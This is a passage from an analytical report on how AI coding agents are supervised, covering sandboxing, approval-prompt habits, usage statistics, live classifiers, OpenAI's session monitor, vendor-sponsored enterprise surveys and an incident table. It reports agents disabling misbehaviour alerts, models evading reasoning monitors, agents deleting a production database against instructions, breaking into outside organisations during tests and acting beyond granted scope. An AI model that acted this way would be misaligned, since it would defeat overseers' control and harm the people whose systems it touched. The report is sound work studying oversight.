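Isolation can also make human supervision easier. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that isolating Claude Code's commands reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands that stay within the permitted folders and network addresses run without a prompt, and the developer is notified if a command tries to go beyond them. The isolation has to cover both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out secret keys it found in a file, and one with open file access could change the system to escape the network restriction.

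At that rate, 200 prompts would become 32. With the consequence display from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewing those 32 would take about 18 minutes, instead of 111 for all 200. Anthropic published no details of how it measured the reduction, and its staff may work on unusually suitable projects. The figure doesn't show that people judge the remaining prompts any better. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter.

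An operator may easily overestimate what this isolation covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in version confines the commands Claude Code runs, but its file tools and its connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine. Confining those too requires running the whole program in a container or virtual machine. The web version of Claude Code also keeps the user's real credentials outside the isolated environment. A separate service attaches the credential only after checking that the agent is publishing code to the permitted branch.

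### Whether the limits survive in use

Defenders of guardrails can fairly object that these results depend on somebody setting the limits correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that writing rules by hand is error-prone. Ma and Schmid tested a similar error in SecureClaw by making it overlook some of the data fields it was supposed to protect. None of 496 attacked scenarios leaked a protected value when no fields were overlooked, but 18 did when 1% were overlooked and 85 did when 20% were. Wrongly protecting up to 20% of the harmless fields had little effect on the work completed, so in this design it is safer to protect too much than too little.

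Limits also break legitimate tasks, and operators who keep seeing failures have a reason to loosen them, just as people tired of prompts write broad allow rules. The quickest way to fix a failed installation is to give the agent administrator rights, which the operator may then forget to remove. Progent's 1.0% suggests that approving every request for wider access need not undo the protection, but those requests were for single tasks. Replacing the whole list with "allow everything" removes the protection entirely. None of these experiments followed an operator for months, so they don't show how long people keep strict limits when they have deadlines.

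A classifier can also apply an instruction that is hard to write as a rule, such as "don't contact anyone who is upset with us", which is a good reason to use one inside the limits. Yang found that fixed rules and a model judge miss mostly different actions, which supports combining them.

Vendors now ship external limits as well as guardrails, which makes the choice between the two less sharp. In Claude Code, Anthropic supplies the isolation, the operating system enforces it, and the operator decides which folders and domains to allow. An organisation can also enforce the isolation for all its users through central settings. An operator who accepts the vendor's defaults without checking them is still relying on the vendor, even though the limit is enforced outside the agent.

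Checking a limit can be simple. Before every run, Davidovich and colleagues tried forbidden operations to confirm that they failed and permitted ones to confirm that they worked. If a required check failed, the researchers didn't start the agent. The mail-order company could do the same by using the agent's account to try to delete a dummy customer and email an outside test address. To test the backup, an employee would have to delete a dummy record herself and try to restore it.

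## Records from agents in everyday use

In everyday use, people choose how closely to supervise an agent, and that choice changes as they get used to it. Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 tracked this change in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

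### Better-placed supervision, or less of it

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. But the same numbers could mean that experienced users supervise less, and that their extra interruptions replace only a small part of the checking they gave up.

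The reasons for interrupting give some support to the second interpretation. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. If the mix of reasons is the same for everyone, beginners corrected the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. Experienced users therefore made roughly one more correction every 80 turns than beginners, while the share of sessions without any approval prompts grew by 20 percentage points.

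Exchanging approval prompts for interruptions may still be a good idea. The prompts gave little protection if people answered them as carelessly as the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and one well-timed interruption can prevent more harm than a hundred reflexive approvals. But somebody has to be watching to interrupt. A person may well follow a 45-second turn to its end, but the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some agents now work through the night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes. He could review the changes in the morning, but presumably nobody was there to interrupt the agent while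 it worked.

The comparison between beginners and experienced users also has a weakness, because the experienced users probably differed from casual users from the start. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And because Anthropic charted the rates of automatic approval and interruption separately, we can't tell whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. If they are mostly different people, some users are hardly supervising at all.

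Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 but 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They seem to have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. This is weaker evidence about safety, since an agent can complete a task and still do something nobody authorised.

### Who was there when the agent acted

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions of agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

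The 73% is an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the traffic. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was moderating a message that a human had written. So at least a quarter of the calls ran with no visible human involvement. Some customers may have reviewed the work later, in systems that Anthropic could not see, but that would not have stopped the action. Even when a person was "involved in some way", they may not have been able to stop it.

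The 0.8% rate is less reassuring for a whole job than for a single action. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and a job took 50 calls, about a third of jobs would include at least one. But these actions must be more common in some kinds of work than in others. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes most changes easy to undo, while an agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action whenever it sends a reply. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often irreversible actions would occur at the mail-order company.

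Most irreversible actions are harmless, and some of those in the sample may have been simulations, which Anthropic could not distinguish from real use. Anthropic's post gives the share of actions that were irreversible and the share that had a person involved, but not how many of the 8,000 irreversible actions had a person involved. If the overall rate applied to them, about 2,200 would have had no one involved.

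Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude's questions make up for part of this difference. In Claude Code, it stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation before an action, while 35%, the largest share, were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

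### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. It took this as a sign that many people click through without reading, but the rate alone cannot establish that. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The 3% that users refuse could include every dangerous command or none. The main evidence for inattention is the experiment with planted commands, where the right answer was known.

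Users push back more often when Claude presents a plan and asks for approval, rejecting it 39% of the time. This is probably partly because they pay more attention to plans, which are written for people to read, than to shell commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger either.

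Many permission prompts never appear because users have switched them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The share of users who had removed most of the restraint is 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

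OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one person's settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

No human reviewed these commands. The 97% covers only the remaining prompts, shown to people who had not yet turned them off. These records also describe habits from before August, when auto mode, which ignores the broadest allow rules, became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In late October Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps, so its next figures may look quite different.

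### What developers do instead of watching

Usage data can show that a person didn't interrupt an agent, but not what the person was doing instead. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers described four kinds of work: setting the agent up, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

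The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took far too long. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, and instead would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers put in most of their effort before the agent carried out a task. They split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, drafted plans with the agent, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to guide the agent. Some kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left every setting at its default, and one used an agent that another team had configured, without knowing which model it ran on.

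After the run, they relied on shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects the developer didn't know

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to him a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another developer ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed.

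The first shortcut, judging the plan and then assuming the agent will follow it, may help explain why people reject so many plans and so few commands. It catches misunderstandings with little effort, but it can't catch an agent that departs from a good plan. Experiments have found weaknesses in other shortcuts too. Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects all passed the supplied tests, and the two model judges in Yang's study often missed the same dangerous actions, so agreement between two agents is less reassuring than it seems.

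The developers checked their agents' work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would depend on. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own behaviour, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each practice is. The developers mostly gave their agents small, quick tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why a glance seemed sufficient. Their experience would be a poor guide to supervising an agent that runs for seven hours.

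### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared outcomes under manual approval and auto mode, using real sessions from May and June 2026. It began with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or above out of 10) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

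Users chose their own mode, and may have chosen it according to the danger, so this was not a randomised comparison. Two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed did choose that way. One, at the payroll software company Gusto, switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, as Anthropic advises. The engineer at Nuro does the same when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many users behave this way, the manual group contains more sessions in which severe harm was possible, and it would look worse even if both methods were equally good. The bias could also run the other way, since people may have saved their longest unattended jobs for auto mode.

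The percentages don't give a rate for all sessions either, because they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. In the following example, only the shares of flagged sessions are Anthropic's, and I have invented the rest of the counts to fit them:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
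| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Here auto mode does better as a share of flagged sessions but worse as a share of all sessions. The reverse is just as possible, and counting harmful sessions that the safety systems never flagged would change both rows.

The grading may also make auto mode look safer than it is. If the grading model sometimes treats a vague remark as consent, as Anthropic's classifier does, it will record some harmful actions as requested, and the 2.4% will exclude them. Even if the 2.4% is accurate, about one in 42 flagged auto mode sessions contained serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for.

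A fairer test would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions. The comparison gives no sign that auto mode made things worse, but it cannot show how much safer auto mode is.

### How often live classifiers step in

Cursor's automatic approver, like Codex's, is called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it judges, and that users are interrupted in about 7% of chats. Only a small share of actions reach the classifier, because fixed lists and isolation handle the rest. As in auto mode, a blocked agent can often find another way without involving the user.

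OpenAI's internal figures are lower still. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the isolated workspace and 720 went to the reviewer, who denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. Vorwerck reports that one team at Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts.

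These rates measure how much the classifiers interrupt work, and they are impressive by that measure, but they are nearly useless as a measure of safety. Cursor's classifier blocks 4% of the actions it judges. If one in 1,000 of those actions is dangerous, at most one block in 40 can be justified. If one in 20 is dangerous, every block could be justified, but the classifier would still miss at least a fifth of the dangerous actions.

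OpenAI's approval rate has a similar problem. Its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had already approved, and Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability. If a tired user had approved something dangerous, the reviewer would have lowered its score by correctly denying it.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks agent sessions for misbehaviour after they finish. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the March 2026 version. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record of a session, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session ending and sends suspicious cases to people.

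Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and some they had not.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly from custom or local set-ups. Out of 20 million runs, that could be as many as 20,000, or 20 for every moderate alert.

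Because this monitor waits for the session to end, it cannot prevent any action during the session. If an agent leaks a file ten minutes into a two-hour session, the alert may come two hours and twenty minutes after the leak. The monitor can still help prevent a repeat. Tarre reports that OpenAI used the monitor's findings to change the agents' standing instructions and related safeguards. The monitor can also prevent harm that has not yet happened, such as harm from a defective change that nobody has released.

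OpenAI has since begun monitoring long sessions as they develop. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. Pausing can prevent the later steps of a harmful sequence, but not the steps that triggered the pause. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

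OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after monitoring of the company's research systems detects a concern. For the highest-priority alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A real violation could therefore continue for an hour after the system detected it. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which would make it hard for many operators to copy.

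Staff can respond much faster than the target. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a training run in September in which a model reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff could investigate while the run was still going, but only after the model had reached the internet.

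All of this depends on a working monitor and an informative record. OpenAI has since reported that its Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although it found this mostly in tests that instructed them to. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that agents later disabled some of the company's alerts during internal coding work.

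### Estimating what nobody caught

All of these records count only what a person or a monitor noticed, so a low number of alerts can mean either that little went wrong or that the monitor is poor. According to Tarre, OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on real traffic.

An operator can try to fill the gap with a miss rate from a test. If every block was justified, then

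**missed actions = blocked actions × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)**

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. At that rate, the seven denials in their snapshot imply fewer than one missed action in 10,000. At the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured for auto mode on ambiguous requests, the same seven denials would imply about 30 in 10,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on which test resembles the operator's own work.

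Comparing the monitor with staff reports, as OpenAI did, is a better check because it uses real cases. But Tarre doesn't say how many reports there were. If there were 20 and the monitor flagged them all, its miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%. Misbehaviour that employees notice is probably also easier for a monitor to detect, and the comparison leaves out anything both missed.

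A random sample avoids some of this. OpenAI's newer system starts with a lightweight automatic screen. A random 5% of the traffic the screen does not flag still goes to a more thorough reviewer, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report from October 2026. If that reviewer finds three problems in the sample, the screen has probably missed about 60 in all. The method is less reliable for rare events, since a 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of ten missed cases. It also can't reveal problems that the reviewer misses.

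The mail-order company could do the same on a small scale by having an employee read ten randomly chosen sessions a week from start to finish. After one week without a problem, up to 26% of sessions could still be bad. After a year and 520 clean sessions, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. Both figures assume the employee recognises a problem when she reads one, which the reviewers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

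## Surveys of organisations that deploy agents

Vendors can count blocks and alerts in their own products, but they rarely see what happens next inside a customer's company. The main evidence on that comes from surveys of the people who run IT and security. The survey that comes closest to asking whether supervision works in time is *Agents Without Guardrails*, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) prepared for Cequence Security in August 2026. According to the sponsor's press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

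EMA asked whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed reports the answers:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes, with measurable impact on the organisation | 29% |
| Yes, but a near miss caught before material impact | 36% |
| No known out-of-scope action | Just over a third |
| Unsure | 1% |

In total, 65% of respondents reported an out-of-scope action, and about 55% of those (36 out of 65) said it was discovered before it did material harm. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) treats the 29% and 36% as shares of the 65%, which would mean that only 19% of all respondents had suffered harm. That must be a mistake, because the four answers add up to 100% only as shares of all respondents. "Measurable impact" covers anything from a data leak to a minor operational problem, and the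 results don't separate these by severity.

### Why 55% is not a detection rate

A detection rate is the share of actions caught, but EMA counted organisations. Suppose 20 companies reported an out-of-scope action, 11 with a near miss and 9 with harm. In this example, each of the 11 had one such action and caught it, while each of the 9 had 50. If those nine each caught 49 out of 50, supervision stopped 452 of 461 actions, or 98%. If they caught none, it stopped 11 of 461, or 2%. The survey result would be 55% (11 of 20) in both cases.

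The 55% also excludes events that nobody noticed. If half of the companies with no known event had suffered an unnoticed harmful one, the share that caught the problem in time would fall to about 44%. In a near miss, harm may have been avoided because an employee stopped the agent, because the database rejected the command, or by luck, and only the employee's intervention is evidence that watching agents works.

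The 65% also doesn't mean that most agents misbehave, because most of the organisations run several. SecureWorld reports that over 43% run between six and 20 agents and nearly 40% run more. If each agent had a 5% chance of being noticed doing something out of scope, a company with 20 agents would have a 64% chance of at least one such event.

EMA's question about response speed is more informative. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 32.2% of respondents said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while nearly 55% would need hours and manual steps. Another 8% would find it at a scheduled review, and 4% only after measurable impact. A response within hours may be soon enough for a deletion but not for a leak. These figures are respondents' estimates of what they could do, and nobody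 timed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that seven organisations (3.5%) told EMA they most often first heard of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner.

### Confidence and what respondents could check

In the same survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents just the access their task required. SecureWorld reports that 38.1% granted broad standing access with periodic reviews, and 7.9% granted broad access with few reviews or none. Nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

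At least 61% of respondents must therefore have been confident without limiting access to what the task required. The 94% combines 48.5% who were "very confident" with 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". If only the very confident are counted, the minimum falls to 16% of all respondents. A company that reviews broad access every month may also have some grounds for confidence.

Forty-six percent of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, which is a worse sign for relying on observation. Some could presumably assemble one with a few days' work, but until then they might not know what to restore from a backup.

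A larger survey had similar results. Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, questioned 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, and the results appeared in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company may know which databases its agents use without having a list of every query, so both answers can be true. But at least 35% of respondents claimed visibility without having the full record a reviewer would need to retrace a wrong deletion.

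Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Built-in guardrails, human oversight and outside containment ranked near the top. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks companies put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, which he says rarely happens.

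This ranking is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring how much companies rely on watching agents and on vendor guardrails. Respondents could name only two controls, so it doesn't show how many companies lack explicit permissions. Many respondents named outside containment, which is an external limit just as explicit permissions are, so they weren't relying on guardrails alone.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half must have done both. The Alliance overstates the second finding in its headline, which is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents". Agents that have been discovered are no longer unknown, and finding them might even mean that the search is working.

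People may also rate their own understanding more highly in a survey than in an interview. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 73% claimed to fully understand their agents' behaviour. Yet almost half of the 18 people the researchers had interviewed beforehand described their understanding as partial or absent. These were different people, so the comparison is loose, but an interviewer can probe an answer by asking what the agent was doing in the background.

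### How the wording changes the count

Estimates of how many organisations have had trouble with agents vary widely. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) reports 80%, from a survey by SailPoint, an identity-security vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance published two quite different figures, one from its January survey for Token Security and another in *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a report for Zenity. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* gives Illumio's exact figures.

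| Sponsor | Published | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | May 2025 | Agents had taken unintended actions | 80% |
| Illumio | October 2026 | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| Cequence | August 2026 | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Token Security | April 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
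| Zenity | April 2026 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Illumio | October 2026 | AI triggered an unauthorised action | 24% |

Illumio's figure of 76% is high partly because it includes bad advice from AI. In 35% of organisations, following an AI recommendation would have created a security risk, and an AI can give such a recommendation without an agent taking any action.

The two 65% results match only by coincidence. In EMA's survey for Cequence, 55% of those with an event called it a near miss. In the survey for Token Security, no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. People asked about an "incident" probably think of events that did damage, whereas EMA offered "near miss" as an answer. The encouraging 55% may therefore depend heavily on the options EMA listed.

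Survey results also depend on how the answers are worded. Just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, but only 8% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity said agents "never" exceed their intended permissions. A careful security manager who knew of no such action could honestly say so in the first survey without answering "never" in the second.

Even a precise question leaves borderline cases. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. The agent went beyond what he intended but stayed within its permissions. This fits EMA's wording, which covers both intended scope and authorised access, but it may not count as a "security incident". Salerno and colleagues planned a survey question about unexpected behaviour but dropped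 it after a trial run because the fixed answers felt too restrictive.

### What the sponsors sell

Companies that sell security for agents sponsor most of these surveys, and the findings tend to show a gap that the sponsor's product fills. Rubrik, another such sponsor, sells software that monitors agents and undoes their mistakes. ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* describes Rubrik's survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders.

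| Sponsor | Product | A finding it published |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence | A gateway that checks agents' actions against policy | Only 34% check authorisation when an agent attempts an action |
| Token Security | Tools that discover agents and manage their access | 82% had discovered unknown agents |
| Illumio | Software that restricts connections between systems | Explicit permissions ranked last among the main controls |
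| Rubrik | Software that undoes agents' mistakes | 88% cannot roll back agents' actions without disruption |

A survey's sponsor can influence which questions respondents see and how the results are summarised. That doesn't make the findings false, and a company that sells a remedy may know the problem well. Token Security paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a post by Cequence's vice president of marketing, goes through EMA's figures and ends by recommending Cequence's gateway.

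Two of EMA's findings can be read differently from how it summarises them. Its figure of 47% for organisations that "cannot reliably inventory" their agents includes 18% who keep an inventory by hand. Manual lists go out of date, but some of these companies may still know what they run. EMA also found that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment in 67.8% of organisations. It presented this as a sign that governance arrives late, but such reviews are also meant to stop unsafe deployments.

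The figures least open to this suspicion are those that don't help the sponsor, such as EMA's finding that 53% of respondents already had an automated central inventory. Respondents' own interests can also bias the results, either exaggerating or understating the danger. A security chief might stress incidents to win a bigger budget or play them down to protect her reputation.

A survey published under an established name can still have a vendor's support. Rubrik also supported a study by Economist Enterprise of 804 senior decision-makers whose organisations all used agents.

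### Surveys without an agent-security sponsor

ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. It sells training and credentials in AI risk, so it gains something from a picture of unprepared companies, but it has no monitoring product to promote. Its question was about AI-generated actions in general, which include those of agents:

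| How humans oversee AI-generated actions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They approve most actions before execution | 36% |
| They review selected decisions or patterns afterwards | 26% |
| They intervene only when alerted to a possible issue | 11% |
| Respondent does not know | 20% |

More than half of respondents (56%) did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, while 32% thought it would take no more than an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% had a documented and regularly tested shutdown process, according to ISACA's account of the full poll.

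This casts some doubt on EMA's figures for speed, where nearly everyone gave an estimate. If so few organisations regularly test a shutdown, some of the leaders who said they could contain an agent within minutes were probably guessing, even though EMA surveyed senior people responsible for security or IT, who should know more than an auditor or a privacy officer.

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. It found that 21% had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and full audit trails. Because the measure combines these, a company with excellent logs but vague limits might not qualify, so the 21% is not an estimate of how many companies monitor their agents well. Deloitte also advises companies on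 AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### How common the practice is

Most organisations appear to have people supervise their agents in some way. In ISACA's poll, the answers for human approval, later review and response to alerts add up to 73%. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 53% of respondents let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous.

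Advance approval of most actions is much less common, at 36% in ISACA's poll, and may be declining. In Illumio's survey, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

Academic surveys of people who build and use agents have found similar results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed agents. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. However, human evaluation can mean judging output after the agent has finished, and the ten-step figure may be out of date now that some agents work through the night.

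Salerno and colleagues asked individuals how they supervise their agents and let them choose several answers. Of the respondents, 52.3% check the result when the agent has finished, 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring and 30.8% review changes step by step. In the same survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views on permissions.

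None of these surveys reports how many organisations rely only on watching their agents and on vendor guardrails. About two-thirds of EMA's respondents did not restrict agents to the access their task required, but some of those respondents may run their agents in isolated environments.

Asking organisations whether they rely on monitoring and vendor guardrails would still not show whether this approach works, because survey answers, like alerts, depend on what somebody noticed. If two companies' agents each take ten out-of-scope actions a year, and the first company notices eight while the second notices none, the second will look safer in a survey.

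Comparing reported harm would be fairer, since serious harm is harder to overlook, but the comparison would need a larger sample than EMA's. About 66 of its 202 respondents granted only the access a task required. If 20% of those and 33% of the rest had reported harm, the overall figure would match EMA's 29%, but the difference between the groups would be barely distinguishable from chance. Companies that restrict access probably also use agents for different purposes than the others do.

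Researchers could learn more by asking each organisation what an agent did the last time it acted out of scope, who or what detected it, how long detection took, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

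## Incidents: what noticed the misbehaviour, and when

Companies and journalists have published enough about a handful of incidents to show what an agent did, who or what noticed, and roughly how long that took. The table lists eight of them. "Internal use" means a company's own staff were working with the agent, and "test" means the company was measuring what its model could do. A dash marks a point the accounts leave open.

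| What the agent did | Setting | Safeguards in place | Who or what noticed | Detection delay | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database (July 2025) | Customer use | An instruction to change nothing | The customer | – | Yes, but reversible |
| An agent at Meta gave advice that exposed internal data (March 2026) | Internal use | An employee carried out the advice | – | Two hours or so at most | Yes |
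| An OpenAI model posted its results on a public site (disclosed July 2026) | Test during limited internal use | Isolation and monitoring | – | Short | Yes, and irreversible |
| Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site | Internal use at Anthropic | Action classifier | The classifier | None | No |
| Claude tried to shut down processes across a computing cluster | Internal use at Anthropic | Action classifier | The classifier | None | No |
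| Claude tried to grant far more access than the user had asked for | Internal use at Anthropic | Action classifier | The classifier | None | No |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Test | Isolation and security monitoring, with production guardrails off | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days at Hugging Face, eight at OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations (disclosed July 2026) | Test | Isolation | – | Months in one case | Yes |

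### When a person was the last check

The Meta incident began when an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information. An employee followed the advice, and the resulting change let engineers see large amounts of company and user data without authorisation for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reported that Meta confirmed the incident but said the data had not leaked outside the company.

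The agent's only unauthorised action was posting an answer. An approval prompt might have stopped it if the colleague had recognised the advice as bad, but a forum post looks harmless, and the experiments with approval prompts suggest that many people would have approved it. The employee then made the damaging change. A guardrail that judges the agent's actions would not have checked that change, and narrower permissions for the agent would not have prevented it, but limits on what the employee could give others access to might have.

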